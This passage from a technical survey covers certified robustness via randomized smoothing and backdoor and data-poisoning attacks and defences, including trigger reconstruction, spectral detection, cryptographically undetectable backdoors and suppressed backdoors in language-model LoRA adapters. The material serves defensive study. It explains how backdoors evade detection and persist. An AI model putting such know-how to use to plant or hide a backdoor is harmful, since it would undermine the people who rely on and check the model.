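This number lies between √d and √D. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large matrices. Awasthi and colleagues instead developed a fast algorithm that gives a proven upper bound. For the subspace they chose on CIFAR-10, the bound was 30.2, compared with √D = 55.4, so the same R gives an l∞ radius about 1.8 times as large as √D would.

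However, Awasthi and colleagues apply this l∞ budget to each image's discrete cosine transform, which writes the image as a sum of wave patterns, rather than to its pixels. The budget limits the change in each pattern's weight, and they argue that this makes sense because a large change in one weight is visible. If the budget applied to pixels, the gain would almost disappear. Brightening every pixel by the same amount produces a vector of length √D times that amount, and any subspace that represents photographs well has to contain nearly all of that vector, so κ would be close to √D.

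### Does a larger volume mean more security?

Pfrommer and colleagues measured each certificate by the volume of the certified set that lies inside the cube of possible images, which has a total volume of 1. They kept 450 of the 3,072 directions on CIFAR-10 and 150 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and fine-tuned their networks on projected images. The final results used 500 test images and a million noisy copies of each.

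| Method | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 median volume | SVHN clean accuracy | SVHN median volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10^−3175 | 91.4% | 10^−1578 |
| Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10^−4377 | 92.6% | 10^−4280 |
| ANCER | 87.4% | 10^−3881 | 91.2% | 10^−4031 |

ANCER certifies an ellipsoid fitted to each image. Pfrommer and colleagues ran it without the component that makes its certificates valid, so their figures for ANCER overstate what it can certify. More recent work on smoothing has mostly changed other things, such as the noise level and the amount of computation. Pfrommer and colleagues' results still appear to be the standard ones for projected smoothing of images.

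On CIFAR-10, projection increased the median volume by a factor of 10^1202. The exponent is so large mainly because the volume of a ball in 3072 dimensions is proportional to R^3072, so making the radius 2.5 times as long would increase the volume by as much. But Pfrommer and colleagues found that the radii inside E were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, whose median volume corresponds to a radius of about 0.5, so the increase comes from E⊥.

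The volume figures are also nearly independent of R. Pfrommer and colleagues use a formula that gives a lower bound on the volume, but the widest cylinder does not give the largest bound. They therefore apply the formula to a narrower cylinder inside the certified one, with a radius of at most 450/(2 × 3,072), or about 0.07, on CIFAR-10. An image with R = 0.5 can thus get the same volume as one with R = 0.1, although an attacker who works inside E may need a much smaller change to fool the classifier on the second image.

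The cylinder's extra volume makes no difference to an attacker who can choose any direction, because she needs only one that works. The nearest points outside the cylinder lie in E at distance R, as far away as the edge of the ordinary ball.

Pfrommer and colleagues measured both effects in another experiment. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers under an l∞ budget and separately limited the length of the perturbation's component in the high-variance directions. The table gives accuracy under attack.

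| Longest part allowed in the high-variance directions | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing, all three l∞ budgets | 79% | 69% | 58% | 35% |
| Ordinary smoothing, l∞ budget 8/255 | 76% | 65% | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary smoothing, l∞ budget 16/255 | 71% | 60% | 50% | 28% |
| Ordinary smoothing, l∞ budget 32/255 | 59% | 50% | 39% | 20% |

A larger l∞ budget did not help the attacker against the projected classifier, as the proof predicts. At 32/255, projection improved accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points. But perturbations with a length of at most 1.0 in the high-variance directions reduced the projected classifier's accuracy from 79% to 35%, and at the smallest budget it had almost no advantage. Projection therefore helps against an attacker who has a large budget and uses part of it in E⊥, but it gives little protection against one who concentrates on E.

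Evasion attackers have good reason to concentrate on E. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprojected CIFAR-10 network using only the roughly 2,450 of 3,072 directions that together hold 1% of the variance. These attacks succeeded about as often as unrestricted ones, but only with an l∞ budget roughly four times as large. By the scaling law that Godfrey and colleagues tested, a random subspace of that size would require only about 1.25 times the budget, so the network seems to have been more sensitive to directions in E. The factor of four may be too high, because the restricted attack ran for 5 steps and the unrestricted one for 40. Training with noise may also have made this network less dependent on fine detail.

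The cylinder is most useful against a backdoor attacker, who can train the model to respond to a long trigger in E⊥. But the certificate covers a visible trigger only if the trigger lies almost exactly in E⊥. A 3 × 3 patch that turns black pixels white in a CIFAR-10 image changes 27 entries by 1, so it has a length of 5.2. With R = 0.5, the certificate covers this patch only if η is above 0.995. A random direction would have an η of about 0.92, which would leave a component of length 2.0 in E.

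Defenders can also limit smoothing to the directions an attacker controls. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) does this for a detector based on a language model. An intruder can set the port numbers and packet sizes of her own traffic but not the server's replies, so Li adds noise only to the features the intruder can set (14 in one dataset). The certificate covers small changes to these features and no changes to any others, whereas the cylinder allows unlimited changes outside its subspace. The certificate therefore applies only to the restricted attacker described earlier, and it fails if she controls any other feature.

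On that dataset, the detector abstained on up to 68% of inputs when Li added noise to every feature, and on 8% when Li added noise only to the features that the intruder controls. Most of the improvement came from using the same kind of noise in training and certification. Smoothing a random subspace with matching training gave results within two percentage points on average, although it would not have certified the features under the intruder's control.

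### Certificates against poisoned training data

The certificates so far compare the outputs of one trained model on two inputs. If an attacker may have tampered with the training data, a defender also wants to know whether the tampering changed the model. In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) compare two training sets while keeping the test input fixed.

Their attacker adds patterns δ₁, …, δ_r to r training images and gives those images her chosen label. The defender makes many copies of the whole training set, adds different noise to each, trains a classifier on each copy, and takes a vote. Mathematically, this is randomized smoothing with the entire training set as the vector. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, that vector has 47 million entries. The certificate guarantees that the label of a test input, with or without a trigger, would be the same if the patterns had not been in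 the training images, provided that

√(‖δ₁‖₂² + … + ‖δ_r‖₂²) < R.

All the poisoned images share this budget. If R = 1 and the attacker poisons 600 MNIST images, 1% of the training set, with patterns of equal length, each pattern must be shorter than 0.041. The single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues used in *BadNets* has a length of about 1, so one poisoned image would use up the budget. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adds noise to both the training data and the test input. Its tests on part of MNIST showed that certification was possible in principle but that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness.

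Weber and colleagues' guarantee also doesn't cover the effect of false labels, because the training set they use for comparison lacks the attacker's patterns but keeps her labels. If she labels 600 stop signs as speed-limit signs, both models that the certificate compares have learned from those false labels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) addresses changed labels separately.

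Rose and Oprea (2026) combine these cases in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. They give the attacker separate budgets for the number of poisoned examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The defender trains each classifier on a random sample of the training data and can also add noise to the features and labels. The certificate compares a clean test input under clean training with a triggered one under poisoned training, so it covers both stages of a backdoor attack. Weber and colleagues' method is the special case in which every classifier is trained on the whole training set and the defender adds normal noise to the features.

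Sampling helps because many of the classifiers train on no poisoned examples. Suppose 60 of 60,000 examples are poisoned and each classifier trains on 100 random draws. About 90% of the classifiers then train only on clean examples, since 0.999^100 ≈ 0.905. For an unchanged test input, poisoning can shift any label's share of the vote by at most 9.5 percentage points, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 19 points. This holds for triggers of any length or direction, and even if labels are changed, as long as the number of poisoned examples is small. However, accuracy suffers because 100 examples are too few for most tasks.

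Projection could let Weber and colleagues' budget cover more or larger patterns. If the defender projected every training image onto a fixed E before adding noise, only the parts of the patterns that lie in E would count towards the sum. But she would have to estimate E from separate, trusted data, because the patterns in a poisoned set could change the estimated subspace, as the contaminated calibration windows did in the mobile-network tests.

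The training certificates don't help someone who downloads a finished model, because the attacker carried out the training. That user can apply projected smoothing, which needs only the model's answers, but may get small radii or frequent abstentions if the model performs badly on noisy inputs. On two datasets, Li's detectors reached certified accuracies of 14% to 57% before training with noise and 68% to 100% afterwards.

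### When the original prediction is wrong

Both kinds of certificate guarantee that a label would stay the same, but the label may be wrong. A classifier that calls every image a cat never changes its output, so a defender can certify it against perturbations of any size. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts only correct labels whose certified radius is large enough.

In deployment, the defender computes the certificate around the input she receives, which may already contain a trigger. If the part of the trigger in E is shorter than the certified radius, the trigger did not change the label. If it is longer, a well-trained backdoor can make the classifier assign the attacker's label to almost every noisy copy of the input, which gives the defender a large certified radius for a wrong label.

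Projection can also activate a backdoor in clean inputs, as in the example of the controller that failed when one coordinate became zero. If the projected classifier gives the attacker's label both with and without the trigger, the certificate is valid, but it only guarantees that adding the trigger does not change the label.

For poisoned training data, Weber and colleagues' certificate guarantees the same prediction as the model that the defender would have obtained without the patterns. That model might misclassify the test input because of false labels, too little data, or an ordinary adversarial perturbation, and the certificate would then guarantee the same mistake. A defender can estimate how often such errors occur by testing the model on trusted images with known labels, but this does not show whether the prediction for a new input is correct.

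## Whether a defender can find an unknown trigger direction

A defender who projects or smooths her inputs doesn't need to know the trigger, but she loses clean information along with it. If all triggers lay along one line and she knew the line, she could delete that direction and keep everything else. A low-dimensional trigger can therefore be removed with little loss of clean information once someone has found it, but it may still be hard to find.

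A defender has almost no chance of finding the trigger by trying random directions, because a random direction barely overlaps with any particular one in a space with as many dimensions as ImageNet's. The defender needs a clue from the model's responses or its training data.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, the search for a small mask and pattern described earlier, dates from 2019 and gets its clue from the model's responses. For each label t, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, look for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise

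loss(f((1 − m)∘x + m∘Δ), t) + λ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean images x. The loss measures how far the classifier f is from answering t. The entries of m lie between 0 and 1, so their sum ‖m‖₁ is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The search adjusts λ so that the trigger still sends more than 99% of the clean images to t.

The defender then checks whether one label has an unusually small trigger, which would suggest a backdoor. For example, if the trigger sizes for five labels are 12, 45, 50, 55 and 60, the median is 50 and the median distance from it is 5. Multiplying this distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 7.4. The trigger of size 12 is 38/7.4 ≈ 5.1 of these units from the median, above the alarm threshold of 2.

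In tests on six infected image classifiers, this anomaly score was above 3 every time, and it was below 2 for the matching clean models. The search also flagged 23 uninfected labels out of 1,283 in one face-recognition model. It found these trigger sizes, measured by ‖m‖₁:

| Infected model | Attacker's trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
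| YouTube faces | 25 | 23 |
| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574 |

In the first four models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the original. In the last two, it looked different and appeared elsewhere, but worked just as well. In those two models, the search found a sufficient subspace that did not contain the attacker's trigger. A defender who blocked only the reconstructed pixels would leave the original trigger intact. Wang and colleagues therefore also compare internal activations, and find that both triggers strongly activate the same neurons.

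Wang and colleagues describe a backdoor as adding a "trigger dimension", but their search minimises the number of pixels rather than the number of dimensions. If an attacker blends one fixed pattern into a 32 × 32 image at a strength of 0.1, the mask has a size of about 102, compared with 16 for a 4 × 4 patch. The larger size makes the blended pattern harder to distinguish from the triggers found for uninfected labels.

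The search also failed against the warps and input-specific triggers described earlier. Wang, Mei and colleagues report in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that reconstruction misses triggers that change an image's style. Zhu, Ning and colleagues study backdoors that misclassify only one or a few chosen images and have no trigger to reconstruct.

### Poisoned examples along one direction

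A defender who trains her own model on untrusted data can look for the poisoned examples instead. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a network on the data and record its internal features for every image with a given label. They subtract the average and find the top singular direction, along which the features vary most. They remove the images that lie furthest out along it and retrain the network.

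The method exposes the attack because poisoned images add variance. Let p be the poisoned share of the images with one label, and let Δ be the difference between the average features of clean and poisoned images. Mixing the two groups adds p(1 − p)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. In the mobile-network tests, the same effect pulled the attacker's direction into E when the calibration data was contaminated.

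Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the groups are separable if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/p.

This means that, for some threshold along the top direction, less than a share p of the clean images lie beyond it and less than a share p of the poisoned images lie within it. The condition assumes exact averages. For a finite training set of n images with k features each, the constant rises from 6 to 10, and n must be at least of the order of k log(n)/p.

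If σ = 1 and p = 5%, the condition requires ‖Δ‖² ≥ 120, or a gap of about 11. Mixing then adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 120 = 5.7 to the variance along Δ. Each group's own variance is at most 1 in any direction, so the top direction lies close to Δ. If it lies exactly along Δ, the overall average is about 0.5 from the clean centre and 10.4 from the poisoned one. We set the threshold at a distance of 5 from the overall average. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any variable can be far from its average, at most about 5% of clean images lie beyond this threshold and at most 3.5% of poisoned images fall short of it.

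The guarantee requires a gap of 7.7 when p = 10% and 24.5 when p = 1%, so an attacker who needs few poisoned examples is harder to expose. It also allows many false alarms. If 250 of 5,000 images are poisoned, the threshold could flag nearly as many clean images as poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with triggers of one or a few pixels. Before the removal step, the network gave triggered images the attacker's label in 74% to 99.9% of cases. In their main results, removal and retraining brought this rate to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The removal step usually missed fewer than ten poisoned images. It missed the most, 57, with the weakest backdoor, which suggests that the network had separated those images least from clean ones.

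The method did not work on raw pixels, even when the trigger stayed in one place. If average brightness has a standard deviation of 0.1 across photographs, the variance along the direction that brightens all 3,072 entries equally is 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 31. A trigger that changes the three colour values of one pixel by 1 in 5% of the images adds a variance of only about 0.14 along its own direction. The trigger could therefore lie entirely in E⊥ and still be far from the top direction. Internal features work better because the network learns to amplify the trigger.

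An attacker can avoid this amplification. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the features of poisoned images barely differ from those of clean ones. Even when given the poisoned class and allowed to flag 15% of the images, the defence found none of the 100 poisoned images in most tests. Random selection would have caught about 15. The warp attack described earlier also left no separation along the top direction.

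### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Both methods are now mainly of historical importance, though researchers still build on them. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) revisits the spectral method for models trained on program code. The attacks in that paper succeeded every time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned, and it still describes an effective defence as urgently needed.

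For language models, a trigger can be a writing style or a sentence structure, so blocking one example is not enough. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies whether a defender can learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. In experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko could learn rules of up to moderate complexity from one family, using examples labelled by an existing reconstruction method. More complex rules required more extra examples. The results are encouraging for reconstruction, but they depend on the defender having representative examples of triggered inputs.

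### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A defender cannot detect some backdoors in a reasonable amount of time. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a user who pays someone else to train a classifier. The attacker, who trains the classifier, keeps a secret key that lets her flip its answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the attacker's classifiers from honestly trained ones noticeably better than guessing.

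The results depend on the model and on what the defender can see:

| Model | Defender can see | Problem assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to queries | Inverting one-way functions |
| Random Fourier features (one hidden layer of cosines) | All weights and training data | Certain lattice problems |
| One hidden layer of ReLUs with random weights | All weights and training data | Finding a sparse hidden direction (sparse PCA) |

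Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that the lattice problems are hard, but much of modern cryptography relies on both assumptions. A defender with unlimited computing time could still detect the backdoors.

The Fourier-feature backdoor is the clearest example of a simple trigger that is hard to find. Its trigger is the key itself, a fixed vector that the attacker adds to every input. All the triggers therefore lie on one line, but no efficient test can reveal that the line exists. The vector can also be short, with length around D^c for any fixed c > 0. For D = 150,528 and c = ¼, that is about 20, ignoring constants, compared with √D ≈ 388. But anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can recover the key by subtraction, and could then project it away.

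Spectral methods fail here because the secret direction does not stand out in the covariance. A variable that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal variable, even though their distributions are very different. Similarly, the attacker draws the first-layer weights from a distribution that has an unusual pattern along the secret direction but otherwise looks normal. Someone who knew the direction would see the pattern immediately, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that detecting it without the key is as hard as the lattice problem.

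The theorems in which the defender has full access to the weights cover fairly simple models, where the hidden layer is random and honest training fits only the output layer. Practitioners normally train every layer. The paper leaves open whether these backdoors would survive further training. The backdoor for arbitrary classifiers does survive it, because the attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent no longer changes its weights. A defender who inspects those weights might notice the added mechanism, but still could not find an input that triggers it.

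These results also limit what a defender can certify. If an honestly trained classifier has no adversarial examples, an attacker can produce a backdoored classifier that looks the same but has an adversarial example near every input, so no efficient procedure can certify the honest classifier without also passing some backdoored ones. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies a new, smoothed classifier, though the guarantee holds only within the certified radius.

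Kaneko shows that if an attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers influences training only through the labels of her examples, she cannot install a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. If training on m labelled examples installs the rule, a defender with m such examples can run the same procedure and learn it just as well. The 2022 constructions avoid this limit because the attacker controls the random numbers used in training or changes the model directly. Kaneko's proof also assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, which a defender lacks when nobody has used the backdoor yet.

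### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, for example by projecting onto E. The Fourier-feature theorem does not establish where the key lies relative to E, so projection may or may not remove it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the correct labels follow a simple enough rule, instead of assuming anything about the trigger. The defender can then compute the answer for one input from the model's answers to others.

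For example, suppose that the correct answer is a linear function with f(0) = 0, and that the model is right on 99% of ordinary inputs but may be wrong on the input x that interests the attacker. For a randomly chosen u,

f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u).

If x + u and u both look like ordinary random inputs, the model answers both correctly at least 98% of the time. The defender queries both points for many choices of u and takes the median of the results. The attacker can corrupt the model's answers at and near x, but the defender never queries those points, whereas randomized smoothing queries only points near x. Choosing pairs of inputs that each follow the data distribution is the difficult part, and much of the proof concerns it.

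The paper covers these classes of functions:

- For labels close to a linear or polynomial function of real-valued inputs, the defender can correct the answer for one input at a time.
- For labels close to a Fourier-heavy function, she can produce a whole clean model. These are functions of yes-or-no inputs that, roughly speaking, combine a few patterns with large weights. They include functions that depend on only a few inputs, and shallow decision trees.

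The defender needs only the model's answers, and the guarantee holds for any backdoor as long as the model is accurate enough on average. Under this guarantee, the defender's corrected answers will be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. They will be accurate on average, though any single answer may still be wrong. The method must also take fewer resources than training a new model, or the defender would have no reason to use the untrusted one.

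The paper shows that secure removal cannot work for every distribution, so any guarantee must assume something about the data. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or the best moves in Breakout are close to a low-degree polynomial of the pixels, so the guarantee does not cover the main examples above. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

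### Suppressed backdoors in language models

Defenders have also projected away directions inside language models. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) tests this on LoRA adapters, small add-ons that people share to customise a model. An adapter leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a multiple of the product BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. In these experiments, BA has rank at most 8, so the adapter can change a module's output in at most 8 directions.

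Fu and Gao run the model on the same instructions with and without an added phrase and record how the adapter's output changes in each module. They find the main direction u of this change and replace B with (I − uuᵀ)B. On a poisoned model with half a billion parameters, this reduced the attack's success rate from 60.4% to 0.0% on 240 queries. It also worked on five of the six other model configurations. On the sixth, it reduced the rate only from 17.5% to 16.2%, apparently because the backdoor was spread over all eight directions.

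The defender did not need to know the trigger. Harmless phrases such as "thank you" produced nearly the same direction, because B strongly amplifies one direction whatever the input. However, clean adapters also strongly amplify one direction. When Fu and Gao applied the projection to an adapter trained to give short answers, the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters. The method therefore finds a direction to remove but does not show whether it belongs to a backdoor. The projection's effectiveness also depends on the trigger. When the trigger was a sentence rewritten with a double negative, 54.2% of attacks still succeeded after the projection.

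Fu and Gao tested whether the backdoor was really gone by further training the half-billion-parameter model on five poisoned examples. The table gives the attack's success rate on 12 prompts after each pass through those examples.

| Starting model | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned adapter, one direction removed from B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned adapter, six directions removed from both A and B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
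| The same, with directions from a clean adapter added | 0% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Original model without an adapter | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapter trained on clean data | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |

The projection left part of the backdoor in place, since the model relearned it in one pass and the original model needed two. Its loss on the poisoned examples during the first pass was also much lower, 0.399 compared with 2.270. Removing more directions eliminated this head start in this model but not in another tested with the same method. Adding clean directions slowed relearning further, but in a larger test the success rate after two passes was 43.3%, about the same as for an adapter trained on clean data.

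The jump from 0% to 100% makes the practical difference look larger than it is. An attacker who can add five poisoned examples to later training can also plant the backdoor in the original model with one more training pass. Every retraining example contained the trigger and the attacker's response, so the experiment does not show that a suppressed backdoor would return during ordinary training on clean data.

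These directions lie in the outputs of modules inside the network, so the results do not test the subspace trigger assumption, which concerns directions in the input. A projection onto E leaves the backdoor intact in the model's weights, so the backdoor will work again if someone runs the model without the projection.
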